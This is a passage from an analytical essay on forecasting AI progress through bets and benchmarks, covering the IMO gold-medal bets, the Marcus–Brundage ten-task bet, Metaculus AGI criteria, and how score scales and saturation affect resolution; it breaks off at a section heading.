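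Checking the training-run milestone would have taken only a short calculation. With 3.5 years left, computation that doubled every six months would double seven times, a 128-fold increase. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, the rate given in the bet's rules, the cost of the largest run would rise by 128 × 0.7³·⁵, or about 37-fold. If the largest run cost $27 million at the start, the largest run at the deadline would therefore cost about $1 billion.

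Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, although he did not think he had formally lost yet. GPT-4, released two days earlier, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the milestone required more than 80% in each of 57 subjects. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. They would have lost the 2026 bet even if they had waited, because by the deadline AI had reached gold-medal level at the IMO and companies had reported scores above 90% on MATH.

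The loss changed Barnett's larger view only partly. Over about two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. He had said from the start that he saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and large economic effects, and none of the seven milestones measured that gap. One reader nonetheless thought he should now accept that dangerous AI would arrive between 2025 and 2029.

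### Forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal

Yudkowsky and Christiano's forecasts about the IMO came out of their search for something to bet on in late 2021. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, first thought a gold medal for an AI by 2025 was out of reach, but settled on 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%". In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and included a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

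The 169 superforecasters and subject experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity were more doubtful about the same achievement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. On average, superforecasters gave the four actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

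At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. However, people first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems ran for two to three days, while students get 4.5 hours for each day's three problems.

In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five problems and scored 35, enough for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model worked in ordinary language within the time limit, and that the contest's coordinators marked its answers by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI had announced the same score for its own model two days earlier. Willison (2025) noted that both models solved the same five problems and failed the sixth, which counted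 as the hardest under Christiano's rule. His 4% forecast for the hardest problem therefore did better than his 8% forecast for gold.

Yudkowsky was closer on the medal, but he also thought it unlikely. The Brier scores are 0.71 for his 16%, 0.85 for Christiano's 8% and 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3%. As evidence about whose judgement to trust, the result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by a likelihood ratio of 2 and over the superforecasters by about 7. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano over Yudkowsky by only about 1.1 (0.92 / 0.84).

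Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. A silver medal would not change his view, because he had considered it much more likely. Stating this in advance stopped either man from deciding afterwards that the 2024 result had been the important one.

### What the traders argued about

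Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* attracted about 2,900 traders. The market would resolve yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to work out what each man would accept.

Timing caused the most trouble. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had objected to requiring developers to release their model publicly before the contest, and had restated his forecast as "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". In July 2024 the question's title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", and the traders disagreed about what the new title allowed.

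Early in 2025 one trader, AdamK, argued that OpenAI's o3 should count if it could win gold on the 2024 IMO problems without having seen them. Eric Neyman replied that o3 did not exist when students sat that contest, and he bet 10,000 units of Manifold's play money on "no". Christiano then said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Another trader pointed out that solutions to IMO problems appear online almost immediately, so any model trained later in the year might have them in its training data. A company could say it had filtered them out, and the outcome would then depend on whether "two random people" believed it.

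The traders also noticed that the rule favoured yes, because only one of the two men had to agree, even if the other objected. The question's creator confirmed this, though he said he would first wait for the two to try to agree. Manifold had opened a parallel version for sweepstakes prizes, but closed it because the resolution criteria were "not really good enough".

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano published detailed rules for his own concession.

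| Point in doubt | Christiano's rule |
|---|---|
| Partial credit | None; the AI must answer enough problems fully correctly for gold |
| Time | 4.5 hours for each day's problems; if a company would not say how long a very large computation took, he would assume it took longer |
| Attempts | The AI may draft many proofs but must submit one; the company may not make a hundred full attempts and report the best |
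| Built before the contest | The software and hardware exist, and someone has chosen the settings, before anyone sees the problems |
| Marking | The company may mark its own answers if its conclusion looks defensible |
| Late attempts | Within a week, he would trust the company unless there was a clear sign of changes; after that, less so |

Christiano added that allowing attempts until the end of the year would have raised his forecast from 8% to 10%. He said that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such an attempt, then "we just weren't predicting the same event". The July results prevented that dispute. Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the question resolved yes.

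Other questions about the same contest came out differently. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no on 29 July because the winning models were not available to the public. OpenAI's, for instance, was an experimental model that the company did not plan to release for months. A question on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade with real money, used the websites of two other projects as its sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* shows $1 million in trading on this question, with final trades at 99.9 cents on the dollar for "no". Anyone who had bought "yes" because they correctly expected Google or OpenAI to do well would have lost their money.

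In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a bettor avoided this by removing the public-release requirement and naming the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle disagreements.

### Where borrowed tests fail

Test designers choose a pass mark or marking method for their own purposes, so it may not measure what bettors care about. The APPS milestone was meant to show that an AI could write correct programs, but DeepMind's researchers found that an incorrect program could pass every check. The IMO had a similar weakness. In 2022 a former silver medallist warned Christiano that specialised software could already solve most geometry problems by brute calculation. The medallist thought that such software, with a few similar tricks, might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without being able to solve its hardest problem. Christiano later estimated that an AI limited to the more mechanical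 kinds of problem would win gold in 10–20% of years.

The models behind the 2025 medals, by contrast, wrote their proofs in ordinary language and solved problems of several kinds. But the medals may show less of a leap than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Deep Think realised potential already visible in public models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest, solved one medium-difficulty problem and got much of the credit on two easier ones when testers kept the best of four answers. The 2025 exam was also unusually easy apart from its last problem. A medal threshold turns gradual improvement into a yes or no, and the date when the answer changes depends partly on which problems the organisers choose.

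The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but it did not review the system that produced them. The time limit, the number of attempts and the absence of human help therefore rest on Google's account. Barnett and Besiroglu's dishwasher clause relied on developers even more. In a dispute, they would have emailed the paper or video's first author to ask whether the robot met the terms.

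Leaked test questions are harder to rule out with an old benchmark than with a new contest. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded any model that had trained on test items, but outsiders can rarely check whether a model has. *MathArena* (2025) deals with the problem by testing models on competition problems as soon as they come out. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition.

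Benchmarks can also change before a forecast resolves, or nobody may run them in full. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict several scores for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the RE-Bench score came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the benchmark's seven machine-learning problems, and that newer models might have scored higher if someone had tested them. The maintainers of OSWorld, which tests whether an AI can use a computer, changed most of its tasks in July. Forecasters were also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but nobody could resolve that question because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

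The forecasters also expected companies not to publish high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, for fear of scrutiny. Partly for this reason, their median forecast was 62%, while the result was 82%.

### Setting a threshold from a trend

Barnett's mistake suggests starting from a trend line when choosing a threshold. The line shows whether a proposed threshold would require progress to speed up, hold steady or slow down. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the groups' median forecasts did not clearly beat it. This was partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly, but a trend line is still a sensible place to start.

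A forecaster can set a threshold by starting from the latest value of a measure that has been taken repeatedly in the same way. For example, METR measures how long a software task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. Suppose the best model manages 20-hour tasks on 1 January 2027, and a believer and a sceptic want a threshold for 1 January 2028.

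Each side then extends the trend it believes in. The sceptic thinks the recent pace is a burst and expects a return to seven months, and the believer expects 3.5 months to continue:

Sceptic: 20 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 66 hours

Believer: 20 × 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 215 hours

The threshold should lie halfway between these forecasts, measured in doublings because the trend is exponential. The sceptic expects 1.7 doublings and the believer 3.4, so the midpoint is about 2.6 doublings, or close to 120 hours.

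Finally, both sides say how far off they might be. If each assumes normally distributed errors with a standard error of one doubling, they assign the following probabilities to different thresholds. The last two columns give the probability that an onlooker who began at 50% should then assign to the believer's view.

| Threshold | Believer's probability | Sceptic's probability | Onlooker, if a model reaches it | Onlooker, if none does |
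|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 99% | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| 120 hours | 80% | 19% | 81% | 20% |
| 320 hours | 28% | 1% | 96% | 42% |

At 40 hours both sides expect a yes, and at 320 hours both expect a no, so an onlooker would learn little from the likely result. At 120 hours the two probabilities are furthest apart, so either result would be informative, and an even bet would suit both sides. If they were less sure of their trends and allowed for two doublings of error, the probabilities would be about 66% and 33%, and they might prefer a later deadline.

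The starting score given to forecasters has to be current. The AI Digest survey first listed 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, although OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%. Some people kept reasoning from the lower figure. Forecasters can also overestimate progress if they treat one impressive release as the new normal pace.

Percentage scores cannot pass 100%, so forecasters usually convert them to odds before extending the trend line. A score of 80% is 4 right answers for each wrong one, and two doublings take it to 16 to 1, or 94%. But flawed questions may put the real ceiling below 100%. Estimates of the share of faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified range from 5% to 10%, and the models Epoch AI had tested on it had together solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast for the best single model's score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the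 actual score was 80.9%.

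## Task lists drawn from a sceptic's own standards

Forecasters can ask the sceptic which achievements would count, then use that list instead of an existing benchmark and bet on how many AI will manage by a given date. The sceptic then cannot easily dismiss the tasks as irrelevant. But people often write such lists to make a point, so some items may be hard to judge or require more than the ability in dispute.

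### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus and Brundage announced a bet of this kind on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years, expected very rapid progress. They took ten tasks from lists in Marcus's earlier essays, leaving out any that needed a robot. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

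Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs a probability of winning above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, to expect a gain. Marcus's acceptance shows only that he put the chance of Brundage winning below 91%, and the terms include a note that readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. The winner decides where all $22,000 goes, so the break-even point is still about 91%.

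Soon after the announcement, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. At that probability, his expected loss was 0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000, or about $16,300. A related Metaculus question gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. Forecasters could thus expect AI to meet several of Marcus's standards and still expect him to win the bet.

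A panel that both men accept will decide the result. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone and may take months. They have to decide whether each task is technically feasible with about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of effort, so a task can count even if no company had a commercial reason to try it. Developers may tailor a system to each task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

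Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, but they did not say what a failure would show. That omission mattered in September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Marcus cited the ten tasks in reply, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objected that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and accused critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts.

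Forrester is right about the difficulty, since hardly any human could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. The accusation about goalposts is unfair when applied to the bet, because Marcus had committed to these tasks 20 months earlier. But the list is so hard that a failure is only weak evidence that an AI is not general. Suppose a general AI would have a 40% chance of passing eight tasks and a less general one a 2% chance. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of 20 and raise an undecided onlooker's probability that the AI is general from 50% to 95%. A failure would have a ratio of 0.6 / 0.98, about 0.61, and lower that probability only to 38%.

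### The ten tasks, from easiest to hardest to judge

| Task | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check | A proof checker, on 20 papers from different areas; the system must convert all 20 |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries | Software tests, although passing them cannot prove that no bugs remain |
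| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world | Play on games that are too new for the training data |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | A search for the cases, and lawyers' opinions of the argument |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in *The New York Times*, without unsupported claims | Fact-checkers, and editors' opinions of the writing |
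| Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text | Questions that human readers write and mark |
| Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Questions from human viewers, plus a judgement about humour |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Specialists' opinions, which may take years to form |
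| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Literary taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human involvement | Taste in films |

Marcus and Brundage placed the proof task among the four that push the limits of the most proficient humans, and it is probably the one of the four that AI now does best. Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, in 175,187 files. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran the whole proof through Lean and a second, independently written checker and found no errors (Rubinstein 2026, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). OpenAI's use of GPT-6 Astra is closer to the bet's task. The AGI Society reports that Astra formalised a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, after a stronger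 internal model had written it.

The bet still requires 20 successes out of 20. A system that converts 97% of papers would achieve this only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), and a 90% chance would require a success rate of 99.5% per paper. But the terms do not limit attempts, and Lean rejects faulty conversions, so the system can try again after a failure. A current model would very probably pass if the judges allowed retries.

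The evidence on games is more mixed. In ARC-AGI-3, AI systems have to work out the goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard set-up that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests, and with that set-up it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

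Commercial games are longer and more varied. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported in August that Claude Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. AI agents had done much worse at Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, even with software built to help them. They won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 games two levels higher. Current models can probably learn the basics of many new games, but the bet's wording is "almost any", and the judges would have to choose a fair sample.

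Software benchmark scores don't establish whether a model can do the bet's coding task. The AGI Society lists a score of 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical command-line work. That is well short of reliable, but the benchmark's tasks differ from the bet's task of writing one long program. Nobody seems to have published a test of the obituary, legal or film tasks on the bet's terms.

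In 2025 Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* graded the forecast correct and said that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The result is little evidence about who will win the bet, because Brundage had predicted AI that was "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027 and could easily have expected fewer than five successes by the end of 2025.

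When Astra came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but did not prove AGI, and that he expected many problems with open-ended tasks. The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes his remark on the bet, "No AI to date has succeeded on any, AFAIK". That may be true of formal demonstrations, but the bet counts what is feasible, and the tasks involving proofs and novels probably already are.

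Books and screenplays look much further off. In August the Planned Obsolescence forecaster still described AI agents' writing as poor, and in late November Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #196* that AIs "remain remarkably bad at it". Both expect fast progress in AI generally, so they have no obvious motive to understate the models' abilities.

### Human help in the Riemann proof

The discovery task is harder to judge because the bet requires "little or no human involvement" and people disagree about how much Alpöge contributed to the Riemann proof. In his essay of 22 November, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that "a brilliant mathematician with brilliant instincts" had driven the work. He reasoned that if AGI had arrived, the process would not have needed Alpöge's guidance. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov,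 a triumph of special-purpose brute force that carried over to little else.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave Claude more of the credit and put its name first. He quoted Alpöge's announcement, in which Alpöge wrote that he had guided the pair to the right setting by analogy with a simpler one, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge described one of Claude's suggestions, about how many times to repeat a construction called a theta lift, as enough to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. The theta lift plays the role of a simpler device in an older, related proof.

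Both accounts agree that Alpöge chose the direction and that Claude did much of the hard mathematics. Choosing the direction is more than "little" human involvement in the ordinary sense, so the proof probably fails the clause. Marcus's stronger claim, that current AI could not have done it alone, is a guess. Testing it would require giving Claude the same starting material and computing power without Alpöge, and a failure would be informative only after a serious attempt.

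The bet's limits on labour and computation make the clause harder to apply. Mowshowitz's timeline runs about six weeks, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. One mathematician working full-time throughout would use less than the ten person-weeks that the bet allows for each task. Marcus and Brundage presumably meant those weeks for setting up the system, but they did not rule out a person spending them suggesting ideas. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the proof met the $1 million limit on computation. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge works at Anthropic and has not disclosed how much of its computing power he used.

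A judge would also have to decide whether the proof is a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the problem is clearly important. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus forecasters had expected a solution around 2035, though he thought some of them had not updated their forecasts recently. Marcus objected that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and that he had not heard of any new techniques in it. His objection about length weakened within days, when Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. His objection about techniques conflicts with Alpöge's account, although few people have had time to understand the argument. The second draft of Rubinstein's readable guide was 265 pages long and relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

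Marcus and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from the fact that a program could check the proof. Marcus thinks formal checking makes mathematics unusual, so success there is weak evidence about medicine or business. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he counts AI research among those things. They could both be right about mathematics and still disagree about how many other important problems have answers that a machine can check.

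A clearer clause would specify what the human may do. For example, it could allow a person to choose the problem, pay for the computation and confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but not to suggest a method or choose between methods. The developer would give the judges a complete log of the person's messages. On Alpöge's own account, the Riemann proof would fail this version too, but nobody would have to argue about the meaning of "little".

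### All ten or eight of ten

An all-of-n rule requires success on every item in a list, while a k-of-n rule requires success on at least k of them. If each of ten tasks has the same chance p of success and the results are independent, the chances are:

All ten: p¹⁰

At least eight: p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p) + 45p⁸(1 − p)²

| Chance of success on each task | All ten | At least eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5% |
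| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% |

Allowing two failures makes a large difference and protects the bet from a badly worded task or an eccentric judge, either of which could decide the result if all ten tasks were required. On these assumptions, Brundage needs about an 89% chance on each task to break even.

The real tasks are far from equally likely to be achieved. If AI fails on the book, the screenplay and the discovery, it cannot reach eight of ten. Suppose each of those three has a 20% chance and each of the other seven has a 95% chance. The chance of at least eight successes is about 37%, compared with 0.6% for all ten. Even if the seven were certain, Brundage would need about a 55% chance on each of the other three to reach 91%.

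Progress in mathematics has improved Brundage's position, because the discovery task now looks more plausible than the two writing tasks. But if AI were certain to make a qualifying discovery and certain to fail at the books and screenplays, it would still have to pass all seven other tasks. With a 95% chance on each, its chance of passing them all would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. On those figures, Brundage might reasonably have taken the bet at even money, but not at ten to one.

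As with Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, an AI that succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at others, which reduces the difference between the two rules. The Planned Obsolescence results suggest that this correlation is weak, though, since AI had mastered olympiad mathematics by August 2026 but could not organise a wedding.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) follows an all-of-four rule. A single unified system has to do all of these:

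- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges exchange text with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart
- answer at least 90% of a set of common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

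Under this rule, the date of "weakly general AI" is the date of the last success. If a system managed the four items in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2030, the date would be 2030, whereas a rule requiring only three of the four would give 2025.

The median Metaculus forecast for "weak AGI" moved later while models were improving. It was 18 October 2025 when Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. It had moved into 2026 by February 2025 and to 16 April 2027 by September. In October, the page for the Metaculus question, written by the user Anthony (2020), showed 17 October 2027. One trader on the Manifold market bet "no", citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

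The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that AI had met the question's criteria "in spirit" by 2020, citing GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that played Atari games. But those were two separate systems, and combining their successes ignores the generality that the question was supposed to measure. Blockchain News reported in February 2026 that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, had listed several of the milestones as already met.

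Fable's 50 hours on Pokémon suggest that a current model could learn Montezuma's Revenge within the limit. But Pokémon lets players take as long as they like over each move, while a badly timed jump in Montezuma's Revenge is fatal. A language model that thinks for several seconds before pressing a button might understand the game and still lose. As with Angry Birds, the date also depends on whether anyone runs the test.

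Dropping the game would not clearly improve the question, because it is the only item that requires learning through action, and someone who doubts that language models are general might care about it most. Requiring a system to pass every item makes sense when the claim is that it has no important gaps, provided each item tests something that matters. An eight-of-ten rule suits a list with unreliable items, as several of Marcus's are.

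Metaculus also has a harder question about "general" AI. Manifold's copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses the same criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test in which people can send images and audio as well as text, and judges try to expose the machine. The Metaculus estimate in March 2026 was September 2032, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. Even these criteria may leave something out. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its creator will find it absurd to call the system that meets them AGI, for instance because it could not run a company or develop a medicine. The probability was 76%, but so few people had traded that the figure means little.

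### Low and high thresholds for creative work

"Pulitzer-caliber" and "Oscar-caliber" set a single, very high bar, so AI writing could improve from unreadable to quite good without changing the bet's outcome. In January 2026 the Planned Obsolescence forecaster instead set two thresholds for each of five kinds of work, estimating that AI had about an 80% chance of meeting the low one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of meeting the high one. Two of the five were creative, and both required the AI to work from a one-paragraph prompt.

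| Work | Low threshold | High threshold | Status on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | A four-minute film with at least two characters, a fairly coherent plot and no glaring visual faults | A film of over ten minutes that the forecaster cannot easily tell from those shown at festivals | Low: close; high: possible by December |
| Game design | A two-hour visual novel, a simple game of story choices, as good as the worst ones that sell on the Steam store | A ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen* | Low: probably met; high: clearly not met |

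The game results place AI's work somewhere between the worst games that people buy and a few admired ones. If the question had covered only the high threshold, the answer would have been just "no". Naming specific games also helps, because two people can play *Counterfeit Monkey* and compare it with the new game, whereas "Pulitzer-caliber" covers a century of very different books.

The video thresholds worked less well. The forecaster later decided that they were too close together, since making four coherent minutes may be most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film. The thresholds were also hard to check. Fable, which helped with the scoring, at first scored the low threshold as met, but when the forecaster asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

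Across all five kinds of work, AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than the forecaster had predicted. The forecaster cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the tasks were chosen partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Marcus's list shows a similar pattern, ranging from proof conversion, which is easy to specify, to screenplays, which are much harder. A bettor who drops every vague task to avoid disputes will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

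Marcus and Brundage could have kept the screenplay task and given it two thresholds. AI would meet the lower one if professional script readers did no better than chance at telling ten AI screenplays from ten unproduced scripts by working writers. It would meet the higher one if readers who did not know the source of each script ranked most of the AI scripts above the best human one.

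## What counts as a clear advance

Forecasts about general progress often use phrases like "significantly better than the current state of the art", as Alexander's 97% forecast did. Such phrases don't specify a task, whereas Marcus and Brundage can argue about a particular screenplay. To settle such a forecast, both sides first have to agree which model the new one must beat, on which tasks, by how much and at what cost.

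### Better than what, and at what price

"The current state of the art" can mean the best model when the forecaster writes or the best when the new model appears. Suppose each release scores 3 points above the last, and everyone agrees that 10 points is a significant gain. Under the first reading, the fourth release qualifies because accumulated progress has put it 12 points above the model that led at the start. No release qualifies under the second reading, which requires a 10-point gain over the previous best model.

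"Significantly" is ambiguous too, because a difference can be statistically significant and still be small. On a test of 10,000 questions, a rise from 80% to 81.5% is 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. But the new model avoids only about one in 13 of the old one's mistakes, which few users would notice.

A ranking of models can reverse when cost is taken into account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026. On most of the charts, Anthropic's Fable and Opus models had similar best scores to the OpenAI models, but the OpenAI models reached any given score far more cheaply. On Artificial Analysis' general index, Fable 5.2 led at its maximum reasoning setting, but the leading models tied at 62 when Fable ran at the next setting down, so the outcome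 of a bet on which model was best would have depended on the setting.

### How the scale changes the answer

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, and people usually compare models by subtracting one percentage from another. The alternative is to compare log-odds. For a model that gets a share p of the questions right:

Log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Doubling the odds of a right answer always adds about 0.69, wherever the model starts.

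| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

The first two gains are equal in percentage points, but the first is more than three times as large in log-odds. Log-odds suit forecasting better because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which is roughly a straight line on the log-odds scale. Percentage points can matter more to a user. Someone who has to redo every failed task has ten fewer to redo per 100 when a model goes from 10% to 20%, but only five fewer when it goes from 90% to 95%.

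Log-odds also magnify noise at the extremes. On a test of 100 questions, going from 2% to 4% means two more right answers. That is a gain of 0.71 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.88. The gain from 10% to 20% is nearly twice its standard error. A forecaster who uses log-odds for low scores therefore needs a test with many questions.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) attributes some of his forecasting errors to using the wrong scale. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. He also misjudged the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last. He therefore often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new rates, but the faster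 pace continued.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, from METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
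| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low by 62 percentage points, or 3.5 in log-odds, which is a large miss on either scale. He had also forecast 97% for 2030. A straight line in log-odds between his two forecasts reaches 94% in the spring of 2030, more than three years after AI reached that score.

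OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 came much earlier than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new.

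Todd's title overstates his case a little. Three of his five forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and he was right that AI would not yet visibly affect GDP or employment. His two misses were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters erred in the other direction, expecting a higher score than any model reached by the end of 2025, so someone who tracked only that benchmark would have concluded that AI was overhyped.

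### Single benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the top that their results no longer distinguish them. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this process for MMLU, the multiple-choice test used in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, and then companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score much above 93%.

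That ceiling affects how large the last gains appear. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 the score rose by 3.8 points, or 0.37 in log-odds. If 93.5% is the maximum, the odds should compare the questions a model got right with the answerable ones it missed. The gain in log-odds is then 0.81, which makes a modest improvement look like a doubling of the odds. A forecaster can't be confident of either figure because nobody knows the ceiling exactly.

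Even a test without errors becomes worse at distinguishing models as their scores approach 100%. Suppose two models differ by 1 in log-odds and each answers 500 questions. If the weaker one scores 50%, the stronger one should score 73%, a difference of nearly eight standard errors. If the weaker one scores 99%, the stronger one should score 99.6%, a difference of only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

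Models can reach a benchmark's maximum score within months. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months after GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to score 100% on the game-like benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A forecast that the next model will be clearly better cannot use ARC-AGI-3, because no model can score above 100%.

### Combined indices

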